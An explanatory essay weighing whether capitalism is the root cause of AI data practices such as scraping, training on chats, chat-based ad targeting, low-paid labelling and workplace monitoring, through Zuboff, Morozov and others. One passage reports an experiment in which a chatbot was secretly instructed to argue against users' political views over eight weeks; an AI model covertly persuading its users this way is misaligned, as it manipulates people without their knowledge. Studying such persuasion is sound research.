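# Is capitalism the root cause of harmful data practices in AI, and can incremental reform fix them?

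## AI's data practices and what it means to blame capitalism

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from large amounts of data: web pages, books, photographs, records of what people do online, and the judgements of workers who label examples. Much of this data comes from people who never agreed to its use in AI and weren't paid for it. Critics use the term "data extraction" for taking people's data for commercial use without real agreement or payment. Some of them trace it to capitalism, or to one form of capitalism, and conclude that privacy laws, consent rules and lawsuits cannot fix it. Others blame bad law, monopoly, or costs that companies push onto other people, and expect reform within a market economy to be enough. The dispute covers how organisations collect, label, reuse, sell and keep data for AI.

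### One person's data

Suppose an adult posts photos of mountain trails publicly on Instagram, asks Meta AI (the chatbot inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp) which trail to try next, and asks ChatGPT to plan a week's walking holiday.

The photographs can become training material. In *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, Meta, which owns all three apps, listed public posts, public photos and their captions among its training data, and excluded private messages with friends and family. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the output resembles the examples. Deleting the post afterwards does not undo the adjustment the hiker's photographs made.

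In December 2025 Meta began using people's chats with Meta AI, in most regions, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for hiking boots. Meta excluded health, religion, politics and several other sensitive topics from ad targeting. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, noticed that under the revised privacy policy Facebook also records what other people tell the AI about a user. A friend who asks Meta AI for help with the hiker's birthday present may therefore add to the data Meta holds on the hiker, without the hiker doing anything.

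OpenAI's ChatGPT works similarly. OpenAI trains its models on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out covers only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up button, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. ChatGPT also shows ads, which OpenAI extended to the United Kingdom and four other countries in August 2026, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI says its system picks ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation. OpenAI also says it never sells user data to advertisers or shows them anyone's chats.

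Nobody has stolen the hiker's password. The hiker uses free services, has probably clicked past a few notices, and can change some settings. People disagree about whether that amounts to consent, and more deeply about why companies work this way and what it would take to change that.

### The disputed practices

Five practices account for most of the argument:

- Scraping is the automated copying of web pages in bulk. Developers of chatbots and image generators use it to gather text and pictures for training, personal ones included.
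- Behavioural tracking is the recording of what people do in order to predict what they will want or buy. Meta's use of chatbot conversations to choose advertisements is a recent extension of it.
- Training on user conversations turns what people type to a chatbot into material for later models. OpenAI does this by default with individuals' chats.
- Low-paid labelling is the work of tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. The human rights organisation Amnesty International, in *Violations in the Shell* (2026), includes the maltreatment of data labellers among the harms of generative AI and points to news reports about workers in Kenya.
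- Workplace monitoring is the recording of employees, to judge their work or, more recently, to train AI on it. Meta did the latter to its own staff in 2026.

Amnesty's main concern was scraping. It assessed the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and other tools against international human rights law, using company documents, scholarship and press investigations. It concluded that chatbots and image generators built on bulk scraping are incompatible with the right to privacy. In the accompanying statement, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), Amnesty called on states to prohibit such systems and on companies to stop scraping personal data without consent. Amnesty uses the word "unlawful" throughout, based on its own reading of human rights law rather than a court ruling.

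Amnesty blames design choices, which it says "are not inevitable", rather than capitalism. As evidence that developers could choose otherwise, it offers small language models, which often train on local or industry data. This evidence is rather thin, because a model's size does not determine where its data came from, and a small specialised model cannot do everything people ask of ChatGPT. Amnesty also does not answer the objection that, even if engineers could build a good general chatbot without scraping, a company that did so alone might lose to rivals that kept scraping. In that case, firms could give up scraping only if they did so together.

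Meta's Model Capability Initiative logged employees' keystrokes and mouse movements so that models could learn ordinary computer tasks, such as picking an item from a drop-down menu. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Meta halted the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations.

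More ordinary monitoring software has a similar problem. Researchers from three American universities signed up for nine common products as an employer, logged in as a worker, and recorded what the apps sent out. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reported that all nine sent data identifying the worker to outside companies, and that a third of them could track the worker's precise location outside working hours or while the app was in the background.

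### What "capitalism" covers

Capitalism is an economic system in which privately owned firms compete to make a profit, and those that earn too little shrink, fail or are bought. Private ownership, the pursuit of profit and competition don't always occur together. A cooperative owned by its customers has no outside investors to enrich but still competes for sales, while a state monopoly may pursue profit without competitors. Countries also combine private ownership with very different amounts of tax, welfare and regulation, so a person who blames "capitalism" may mean the system itself or only the American version.

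In a much-quoted remark from a 2021 podcast interview, which Downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* transcribes, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Chiang went on to ask how much people would fear a new technology if the entire world ran on the principles of a country like Denmark, with universal health care and a strong safety net. Chiang thought they would fear it much less, though some technology would still do harm. Denmark has private firms, profits and competition, so the remark is about how a harsher capitalism treats people when technology changes their lives. Out of context, it sounds like a judgment on the whole system. Chiang also had jobs in mind more than data.

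Arguments of this kind belong to political economy, the study of how economic arrangements and political power shape each other, including who owns what, who writes the rules of ownership, and who gains. A political economist would ask why Meta can treat the hiker's photographs as free material, whereas a privacy lawyer might ask whether the hiker consented to their use.

Some people who share this approach's concerns criticize it. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) warned in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a review of research on fairness in the use of data, that focusing on surveillance and the economics of data can hide older structures of domination, including racism, colonialism and administrative control. If they are right, capitalism might be one root cause among several, and ending it would leave the others in place.

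### Three claims about cause

People who blame capitalism for AI's data practices may be making any of three claims, and they often cite evidence for the weakest as if it supported the strongest.

The weakest claim is that capitalism contributes to these practices because the pursuit of profit makes them more common or more harmful than they would otherwise be. Testing this requires comparing cases that differ in the profit incentive and as little else as possible. OpenAI provides a rough comparison, since it trains on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but on business customers' material only if they opt in. The company and the technology are the same, but business customers pay and could take their money elsewhere, which suggests that commercial pressure shapes the default. They also have trade secrets and duties of confidence to their own clients, so the comparison does not isolate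 profit. Still, few people on any side would deny that profit plays some part.

A bolder claim is that capitalism is necessary for these practices, meaning they would never have arisen without it. Researchers can test this by looking at organisations that do not work for investors' profit, such as state agencies, public universities, charities and cooperatives. One clear case of the same practice arising there independently would disprove the claim in its strict form.

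Co-op Legal Services comes close to being a counterexample to the claim that capitalism is necessary for harmful data practices. It is part of Britain's Co-operative Group, which is owned by its members. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reported that it uses an OpenAI-powered system to record staff phone calls, including some with recently bereaved people, and to score each call against more than 50 criteria. Workplace monitoring evidently does not require outside shareholders. But the Co-op competes for customers, uses the data partly to find ways of raising sales, and relies on a commercial supplier's technology. Someone who holds that capitalism is necessary can therefore still point to competition or the influence of the surrounding economy. However, if that influence is enough to dismiss every counterexample, no evidence could count against the claim.

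The boldest of the three claims is that removing capitalism would end the practices. Even if they needed capitalism to get started, they might continue without it, because datasets and trained models would outlast a change of economic system and the new owners might have their own reasons to keep collecting data. Evidence for the claim would have to come from places where the practices stopped after ownership changed or the pressure to make a profit went away.

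Calling capitalism the root cause of scraping means that ending capitalism would end scraping, while removing any other cause would only change its form. The second part of that claim directly conflicts with the idea that incremental reform can end the practice. An incremental reform is a limited change in law, company policy or technology that leaves ownership and the profit motive in place. If such a reform permanently ended a practice and no substitute replaced it, capitalism would not be the root cause of that practice. If companies answered each reform by finding another way to get the same data, that would support the root-cause view.

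The answer may differ among the five practices, and it can take years to become clear. At Meta, a petition and an internal leak stopped the logging of keystrokes without a change of ownership. It is too early to say whether this reform worked, because in September 2026 the programme was suspended, not cancelled. Business Standard reported that Meta would make participation optional if it brought the programme back.

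### Two meanings of "structural"

Structural change, the usual alternative to incremental reform, means changing who owns or controls data and AI systems, or what their owners must do to stay in business. The word "structural" can hide disagreement, because people who agree on it may want quite different things.

In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders blame capitalism for some of AI's problems and call for changes in the rules. They class a model's mixing up facts or falling for a stupid trick as technological problems. They attribute other problems to incentives under capitalism, including who pays for the energy, who shares in the benefits and whether developers steal publishers' content. For example, an AI assistant could free a doctor to spend longer with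 each patient, or managers could assign the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The technology allows either, and market incentives determine which happens. They cite Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, as proof that other incentives can also produce a model.

The division is useful, but its categories overlap. Schneier and Sanders class chatbots' flattery of their users as a technological problem, then explain it by developers' decision to please users, which looks very much like a matter of incentives. In the doctor's case, a public hospital with a long waiting list and a tight budget might use the assistant in the same way. The case therefore supports the claim that capitalism contributes to harm, but not the stronger claims.

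Their "structural reforms" are milder than the essay's title might suggest. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments to tax and redistribute profits, regulators to enforce antitrust law, and corporations to owe duties to people besides their majority shareholders. Private owners would keep their firms and continue to seek profit. Most of this is incremental reform, although antitrust action and wider corporate duties could change what owners must do to stay in business. None of the four measures deals directly with how companies get their data.

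When socialists blame capitalism, they more often mean who owns AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because the public built it. The article was prompted by US senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the big AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). According to a summary by the People's Policy Project (2026), one of Sanders's reasons is that the models learned from everyone else's work, and that this deserves compensation. The plan answers half of the complaint about extraction, because the hiker would get a share of the proceeds but no personal say over the next photograph, unless the government used its shareholder votes to change how the companies collect data.

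Even half-ownership by the public might not change how AI companies behave, because a new owner who needs the same profits may well act like the old one. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also published in *Jacobin*, argues that investors fund AI to cheapen labour and that transferring stock does nothing to change this. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders object that a government holding the shares gains when they rise, so it has a motive to remove regulations and permit the exploitation of workers and users.

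### Four diagnoses and four questions

There are four competing explanations for harmful data practices in AI. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff blames surveillance capitalism, her name for business that turns human experience into data and sells predictions of behaviour. She wants the law to abolish that business while leaving capitalism in place. Marxist and other anti-capitalist critics blame capitalism itself, and think that banning one kind of business would only move the problem elsewhere. A group of legal scholars argues that the law gives companies their power over data and could take it away. The most optimistic explanation is market failure, in the form of monopoly, poor information and unpriced harm to others, which better rules could correct without changing the economic system.

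Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Does profit explain how organisations collect data for AI, when governments and universities collect it too? What have privacy laws, lawsuits and settings changed? Do reforms survive once companies push back? Can public, cooperative or bargained alternatives produce AI that people want to use, without taking data in the same way?

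## Zuboff's view: a form of business that the law should abolish

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the fullest version of the theory in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In her account, Google invented surveillance capitalism around 2001 and other companies copied it.

### How leftover data became a product

Google's search engine kept logs of what people typed and which results they clicked. The company treated these logs as waste until it realised that they could improve the search engine. If most people who typed "walking boots" ignored the top result and clicked the third, Google could move the third one up. Users supplied the data and got better results in return. Google had nothing left over to sell and little revenue.

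In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google to make more money. Advertisers had been choosing which search terms their ads would appear beside, but Google began using its logs to estimate which ads people were likely to click. Zuboff calls this data "behavioural surplus", meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to run or improve the service they are using.

Suppose the hiker searches for waterproof boots in a wide fitting. The search engine needs those words to find an answer, and the hiker's click helps it rank results for the next person. The company may also have recorded that the hiker has searched for boots three nights in a row, lives near an outdoor shop and has just looked up trains to the Alps. These details are the surplus, because the engine can find boots without them but a boot seller would pay more to reach someone with that history. One click can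 both improve the ranking and help predict a purchase, so whether data counts as surplus depends on how the company uses it. Anyone drafting a ban would need to take this into account.

Advertisers never need to see the log. In The Intercept's interview *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, Zuboff recalled hearing Google's Eric Schmidt boast in 2012 that the company did not sell people's data. She explained that companies hoard the data and sell predictions made from it. For example, if a boot shop pays a dollar per click and Google shows its ad to 1,000 random searchers, of whom 1% click, Google earns $10. If Google uses the surplus to pick 1,000 people of whom 3% click, it earns $30. Google's actual revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff attributes most of that growth to the surplus, though the number of people using search was also growing quickly.

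Zuboff argues that competition then pushes companies to collect more data. More data improves predictions, so a company that collects less loses advertisers to one that collects more. Once every rival has plenty of click data, companies gain an advantage by collecting new kinds of data, such as where people drive, how they sleep, or what their voices reveal about their mood. Some of this data comes from home speakers and thermostats.

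Finally, the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. Zuboff's examples include a "buy" button that appears just as a runner's endorphins rise, a car whose engine shuts down when the driver is late with an insurance payment, and the phone game Pokémon Go, whose makers took money from shops and restaurants to bring players to their doors.

Google's accounts are good evidence for the early part of this story. The evidence from the examples of shaping behaviour is mixed. An insurer can disable a car's engine just as effectively when it can predict nothing about the driver, and Pokémon Go players went where the game put the rewards. In both cases the companies have power over people, but it comes more from controlling the car or the game than from knowing the person.

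### The argument for prohibition

Zuboff's case against the business has four steps:

1. Companies take people's data without bargaining for it. The only real bargain is between the companies and their advertisers.
2. They depend on secrecy, because people who understood the taking would refuse it.
3. Rules that accept the taking can only haggle over how much a company takes and what it does next.
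4. The law must therefore forbid the taking.

An obvious objection to calling this taking is that the hiker gets free search and a free Instagram account in return. Zuboff told The Intercept that people turn to such services because health care, schools and banks have failed them, and then have to submit to data collection to get help. She added that when Europeans use their legal right to see their data, they get back what they gave the company but none of the predictions. These are good reasons to doubt that clicking "accept" amounts to agreement, but they don't show that everyone would refuse the deal if a company explained it clearly.

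The claim about secrecy was stronger in Google's early years than it is now. According to a former Google executive whom Zuboff cites, co-founder Larry Page worried about the lobby display that scrolled through live searches, and tried to end the company's annual summary of search trends. But Meta announced its plan to use AI chats for advertising before it started, OpenAI says in its help pages that it trains on individuals' conversations, and people kept using both companies' services. Zuboff could reply that people have come to depend on these services. That may well be right, but then a company can be open about the practice in general and still continue it.

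Zuboff bases her argument about regulation on a comparison with child labour. When the interviewer asked whether online advertising could ever respect people's rights, she compared the question to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old can work in a factory. Zuboff (2026) returned to the comparison in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, a July essay for the Spanish newspaper El País. She argued that societies must abolish business practices that do unacceptable moral and human harm, as they did with child labour and slavery. She had sounded more patient in the same newspaper in December 2025, when she called regulation "a step along the way".

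The comparison with child labour works only for someone who already agrees that taking people's data is wrong at any scale. Most people think child labour is, but far fewer would say the same of a search engine that uses a query to choose a boot advertisement. In *Economies of Surveillance*, a long review of Zuboff's book, Cuéllar and Huq (2020), a California Supreme Court justice and a law professor, praised her detailed accounts of lost privacy and psychological harm but complained of "unwarranted hyperbole". They thought she said little about the benefits of the new tools and made the legal remedy look easier than it is.

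Zuboff's ban would leave most of capitalism in place. She told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "a rogue economic logic" had hijacked digital technology, and that nobody in the room opposed the technology itself, according to openparliament.ca's transcript. She contrasts this logic with that of Henry Ford, who needed workers and customers and so had some reason to pay decent wages. Google's paying customers are mostly other businesses, so it has less reason to treat its users well. Under the ban, Google would stay in private hands and still seek a profit, but would have to earn it another way. The ban is therefore a structural change, though a much smaller one than socialists want. The critic Evgeny Morozov objects that the logic isn't rogue, because ordinary capitalist competition explains it.

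### How well the theory fits AI

In the December 2025 El País piece, Zuboff described AI as surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand, "still based on theft". This is plainly right for some of the disputed practices. When the hiker asks Meta AI about trails and then sees an ad for boots, Meta has answered the question and used the leftover data to predict a purchase. Google did almost exactly this with its search logs. Ads in ChatGPT come close to this, because OpenAI chooses them partly by the user's intent in the conversation.

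Training on conversations is harder to fit into Zuboff's account. If OpenAI uses the hiker's chats to improve ChatGPT, it is improving a service the hiker uses, and Zuboff's definition of surplus excludes data used for that purpose. This looks more like Google's use of its logs before 2001, which Zuboff describes as a fair cycle that gave the value back to users.

Scraping fits only part of Zuboff's theory. Someone who accepts that companies take data without a right to it can call scraping theft too, even though the people whose pages a developer copies may never have used its products. But the part about selling predictions has little to do with scraping, because the result is a model that writes text or draws pictures, not a forecast of what the hiker will buy.

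A law against selling predictions of behaviour would stop Meta from using AI chats to choose ads, but it would not restrict scraping. A broader law against taking anyone's data without agreement would cover scraping, but it would also bind universities and charities that have never sold predictions. Zuboff's language of theft suggests the broader law, while her account of Google mainly supports the narrower one.

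### Companies and the state

Zuboff trusts democratic law to end surveillance capitalism, but also holds that governments helped it grow. In her 2019 book, she argues that the attacks of September 2001 turned American officials away from privacy legislation and towards the data that companies were gathering. Intelligence agencies wanted the data Google was good at collecting, and state and corporate surveillance grew together. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) wrote that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down", but that democratic governments still have the legitimate authority to abolish its basic operations.

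In an essay for Time, Zuboff blamed an absence of law for the gap between what companies know about people and what people know about companies. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski disputes this, arguing that existing law protects the companies' control over data.

Zuboff once placed her hopes in Europe. The El País essay opens in November 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then about to lead the European Commission, presented her with an award and promised that Europe would put rights and trust first. By July 2026 the tone was darker. The essay's summary describes political leaders as improvising from one crisis to the next, and its headline calls the companies "totalitarians-for-profit". Zuboff had argued against that comparison in 2019, saying that totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted to remake people's souls, while Google and Facebook did not care what people believed as long as their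 behaviour stayed profitable.

Cuéllar and Huq see a problem with relying on the state at all. They argue that the boundary between government and corporate interests is porous and that a state with wide control over surveillance could itself threaten liberty and democracy. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow gives an example in a summary of his own book (Boing Boing, 2020). Apple alone decides which apps run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order Apple to remove the apps that kept people's communications private from the state. A government that finds corporate data or control useful has a motive to preserve it that few governments had with child labour. Abolition remains possible, but this motive makes it harder to win than Zuboff's historical comparisons suggest.

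### Does prediction give control over behaviour?

Doctorow's main objection is to Zuboff's claim that companies with enough data can shape what people do without their noticing. He replied that this gives Big Tech "far too much credit" and that nobody has built a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners. Doctorow (2020), in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, argues that Zuboff believes the industry's own sales talk, since companies that sell advertising have every reason to exaggerate how well it works. Doctorow blames monopoly instead, and Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, found him still angry about monopoly and still unwilling to panic about AI. Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, declined to choose between the two explanations, writing "I think it's both."

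Some of Zuboff's evidence comes from people with a reason to boast. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who thought the technology could get perhaps 5% of customers to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. Unlike an interview, a comparison with similar customers whom the chain left alone could establish a figure like that.

Zuboff's moral objection to companies taking people's data holds even if targeted advertising barely works. When The Intercept's interviewer remarked that Facebook's guesses about his interests were often wrong, she replied that outsiders cannot judge how accurate the predictions are, and that accuracy is "almost secondary" because companies have no right to intervene in people's behaviour. Her warning that surveillance capitalism threatens free will and democracy is harder to defend if the methods are ineffective.

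In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden, repeated influence by a chatbot. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, had American registered voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

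Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test on views of social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, the gap would still be wide.

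The covert chatbot's main difficulty was that it rarely had a chance to make its argument. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to steer people towards it. Velez and colleagues also estimated that, even among people who received the covert argument because of the experiment, the effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert remarks were short, and users who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Some users also noticed the remarks, rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to try covert persuasion.

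These results count against one part of Zuboff's theory. She argues that companies gain power by working around people's awareness, but in this experiment the hidden method was the weak one. The results don't show that chatbots are harmless, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Someone who willingly discusses politics with a chatbot may therefore still change their opinion.

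This evidence is harder to apply to commercial advertising. Velez and colleagues studied one policy question, not purchases, and they did not use behavioural surplus to choose whom to approach or when, which is the core practice Zuboff describes. The assistant also had to wait for its users to bring up a suitable topic, whereas Instagram decides what goes into the hiker's feed. And a 1-point change that would disappoint most political campaigners could be very profitable for a company that shows ads to a billion people.

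However, an ad can be profitable without influencing anyone. In the boot shop example, Google earned an extra $20 just by finding people who were more likely to click, and some of them may have been about to buy boots anyway. High advertising revenue is therefore poor evidence of control over behaviour. A better test would be to divide similar people into two groups at random, use behavioural surplus to choose the ads for only one group, and compare what the two groups bought.

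## The view that capitalism itself is the cause

In *Capitalism's new clothes*, a long review of Zuboff's book, the technology and politics writer Evgeny Morozov (2019) argues that her explanation is circular. On his reading, she says that companies collect data because surveillance capitalism requires it. That leaves out why companies began collecting data and what would happen to one that stopped.

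Morozov offered a simpler theory. Technology companies, like all companies, try to stay profitable over the long run by growing faster than their rivals, pushing costs onto other people and using political power, and they collect data where it helps. Uber, for example, was losing billions of dollars a year while investors such as SoftBank kept putting money in. Morozov thinks the hope that Uber would beat its rivals explains this investment much better than a desire for data does. He also pointed out that a theory about profit would still apply if companies moved from advertising to cloud computing or AI. This has held up well. OpenAI was already training on people's conversations when it sold subscriptions to ChatGPT but did not yet sell ads.

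The theory also covers scraping, which did not fit Zuboff's account well. Morozov's 2022 New Left Review essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, compares Google with the music-streaming company Spotify. Both offer a free service and show ads. Spotify spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018, and lost $810 million in 2020. Google doesn't pay publishers in that way for the pages it copies into its search index, and its parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion in 2020. Morozov concludes that personal data makes Google's ads more valuable, but that free pages matter far more. The comparison is rough, since most websites want Google to index them and send them visitors. Developers who scrape pages to train a chatbot get their main material just as cheaply, but may not send the publishers any visitors.

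### Why a better manager would not help

According to this argument, firms that compete for customers and investment have to grow and keep their costs down, or their rivals will overtake them. Data improves AI products, and it is cheapest when nobody pays the people it comes from. A firm that refuses to take unpaid data will therefore have a worse product or higher costs than a firm that takes it, and will lose customers or investors. If this is true, a new chief executive, an ethics code or a different business model won't end the practice, because whoever runs the firm will face the same choice.

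Google's early history supports the point about ethics codes. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus and told investors that doing good would serve them better in the long term. Despite the motto, the company was already using its behavioural data for advertisers by then, as Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) recounts.

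The weakest premise is that a firm which abstains from harmful data practices must lose to its competitors. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that there are substitutes without surveillance for everything Google does. He said companies chose surveillance because it is "wildly more profitable", according to the transcript at openparliament.ca (2019). This is good evidence that profit matters, but a company that could survive on an ordinary profit and prefers an enormous one is acting out of greed rather than necessity, and a different owner could choose differently. A defender would answer that investors compare returns, so a company content with an ordinary profit will find it harder to raise money for the next data centre. How much harder probably depends on the company, and OpenAI's gentler default for business customers suggests that abstaining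 can sometimes be a selling point.

### Two firms and a ban

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell AI assistants that plan walking holidays. Customers spend $100 million a year on them in total. If both firms train on hikers' data without asking, or neither does, each firm gets half of the sales. If only one does, its assistant is better and it gets $70 million, which leaves $30 million for the other. Collecting the data costs a firm $10 million a year in storage, engineers and lawyers. Ignoring all other costs, their yearly profits in millions of dollars are:

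| | Birch abstains | Birch collects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder abstains** | Alder 50, Birch 50 | Alder 30, Birch 60 |
| **Alder collects** | Alder 60, Birch 30 | Alder 40, Birch 40 |

Whatever Birch does, collecting brings Alder an extra $20 million in sales for $10 million in costs, so Alder collects. Birch reasons the same way, so each firm ends up with $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have had if neither had collected. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can escape it by stopping alone, but both would gain from a law banning the practice.

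A ban would work, but so would making the firms pay for the data, because the trap depends on the data being nearly free. If each firm had to pay hikers more than $10 million a year on top of its existing costs, collecting the data would cost more than the $20 million it brings in, and neither firm would collect it.

The ban in the table doesn't require an end to capitalism. Alder and Birch remain private firms that compete for profit, and they earn more of it. Karl Marx noted a real case in the first volume of *Capital*. In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law on children's working hours because competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. The Alder and Birch example shows why a company's promises achieve little. It is a fairly strong argument for binding rules, but it doesn't support the further claim that binding rules must fail.

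Critics of capitalism can reply that firms may have more reason to oppose a ban than in the table. If collection by both firms improves the assistants so much that customers spend $140 million instead of $100 million, each firm earns $60 million after costs. That is more than the $50 million it would earn under a ban, so both will oppose one. Scraping is probably closer to this case, because a general chatbot trained without it would be much worse. Morozov's theory includes the use of political power to protect profits, so he would expect the firms to fight. He also mentions Mark Zuckerberg's argument that breaking up Facebook would embolden its Chinese rivals. Governments that fear losing an industry to each other are in much the same position as Alder and Birch, but have no parliament above them to pass the law.

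Another reply is that a ban on one kind of data leaves companies with a motive to collect other kinds. If Alder can't use hikers' chats, it can still gain by collecting their locations or their friends' photographs. In *The Surveillance Business*, a review of Zuboff for New Left Review, Lucas wrote that after Europe and California passed privacy laws, organisations tweaked their newsletter sign-ups, "but the data overlords marched on". This remark is poor evidence because it doesn't compare what companies collected before and after the laws.

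Removing the motive altogether would take more than a change of owner. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Aaron Benanav, a socialist writer on economic planning, proposes boards of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. The boards would divide investment money among firms' competing proposals and receive no financial return. Birch could then sell less than Alder without losing its funding. But a board that wanted the best route planner for hikers might still prefer Alder's proposal, including its data practices. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Morozov criticises socialists for treating technology as neutral and equally suited to any institution. If he is right, a socialist government that took over today's chatbots would also inherit their need for enormous amounts of text, and would have to decide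 whether to build something else.

### Capital, colonies and cheap work

Writers who blame capitalism disagree about what companies are taking. Jathan Sadowski, a technology scholar at Monash University in Melbourne, thinks data has itself become a form of capital. In *When data is capital*, he describes this capital as rooted in money but distinct from it, and says companies accumulate it for its own sake, trying to capture all data, from all sources, by any means possible. This helps explain why a company might keep ten years of a hiker's locations with no present use for them, as it might hold land it doesn't yet need. Alder and Birch, by contrast, collect only data that makes them money. Sadowski's version therefore predicts more hoarding, and a rule that restricted only how companies use data would let them keep everything they had stored.

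The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare taking data to taking land. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they argue that turning social life into data is the first step in a new form of colonialism, which appropriates human life and annexes it to capital. Historic colonialism supplied the resources from which capitalist economies later grew, and they think taking data may have equally far-reaching consequences. On this view, companies are helping to create a future economy as well as making money now. Michael Kwet, who also writes about digital colonialism, calls for the abolition of Big Tech.

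The comparison captures the scale of the taking and how confidently companies treat other people's lives as free material. But colonists who took land deprived people of it, often by killing them, whereas the hiker still has the photographs after Meta has trained on them. States also ran colonies, and not always for profit, so if data colonialism resembles the old kind, the taking might well continue under governments that had abolished private companies. This version of the view therefore gives weak support to the claim that ending capitalism would end the practice.

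Companies do pay for labelling, so the complaint there is the more familiar one of low wages. *AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, draws on Time magazine's report that workers in Kenya received as little as $1.32 an hour to label text for ChatGPT. They read examples and marked those that were racist, sexist or otherwise harmful, and their labels trained the model to recognise such material and avoid producing it. OpenAI, which was worth $80 billion by early 2024, hired them through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that has also hired African workers for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

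Marxists call this exploitation, meaning that owners keep the difference between what workers' labour brings in and what the workers earn. Nobody can say how much of the $80 billion came from the labellers, since engineers, computers and scraped text all contributed. The pay figure dates from January 2023, so it doesn't show what labellers earn today. But the competition argument predicts this pattern. The work could be done almost anywhere, and a company that needed to keep costs down bought it where labour was cheap. Ajunwa puts some of the blame on a global labour market without adequate international protections, which governments could in principle supply.

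Ajunwa's larger subject is "captured capital", data that employers pressure workers into giving up and then use to automate their work. One film extra had to stand before a row of cameras and look scared, then surprised, while the studio made a digital replica of her body. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use it. Meta's logging of its employees' keystrokes also fits the description almost exactly. The hiker gets a free service in return for data, but these workers are paid only for their work.

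Ajunwa's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis might suggest. Workers could receive a share of the gains from automation, license their data to firms, or receive a guaranteed income paid for by the firms. All three leave the firms in private hands. Under licensing, a company like Alder would have to pay for data that is now nearly free, but workers who fear for their jobs may license it for very little. Other actors told reporters they had felt unable to refuse the scans.

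### The quarrel over technofeudalism

Some left-wing critics think the largest technology companies have moved beyond capitalism. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, calls the new system technofeudalism. His example is someone looking for an espresso machine on Amazon. The algorithm, which already has data on the customer's habits, selects which sellers to show, and the maker of the chosen machine pays Amazon up to 40% of the price. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) calls this cut a "cloud rent". Rent here means income from controlling something other people need, as a landlord does, rather than from making anything. Customers strengthen Amazon's hold with every click and review, which Varoufakis describes as free labour.

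Varoufakis says that this kind of capital "produces nothing" except power over people, and that it has killed capitalism. The claim that it produces nothing is hard to believe of a company whose warehouses and vans deliver goods to customers. He also writes that governments rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for their archives and health data. Those governments are receiving a service, even if they may be unwise to depend on it.

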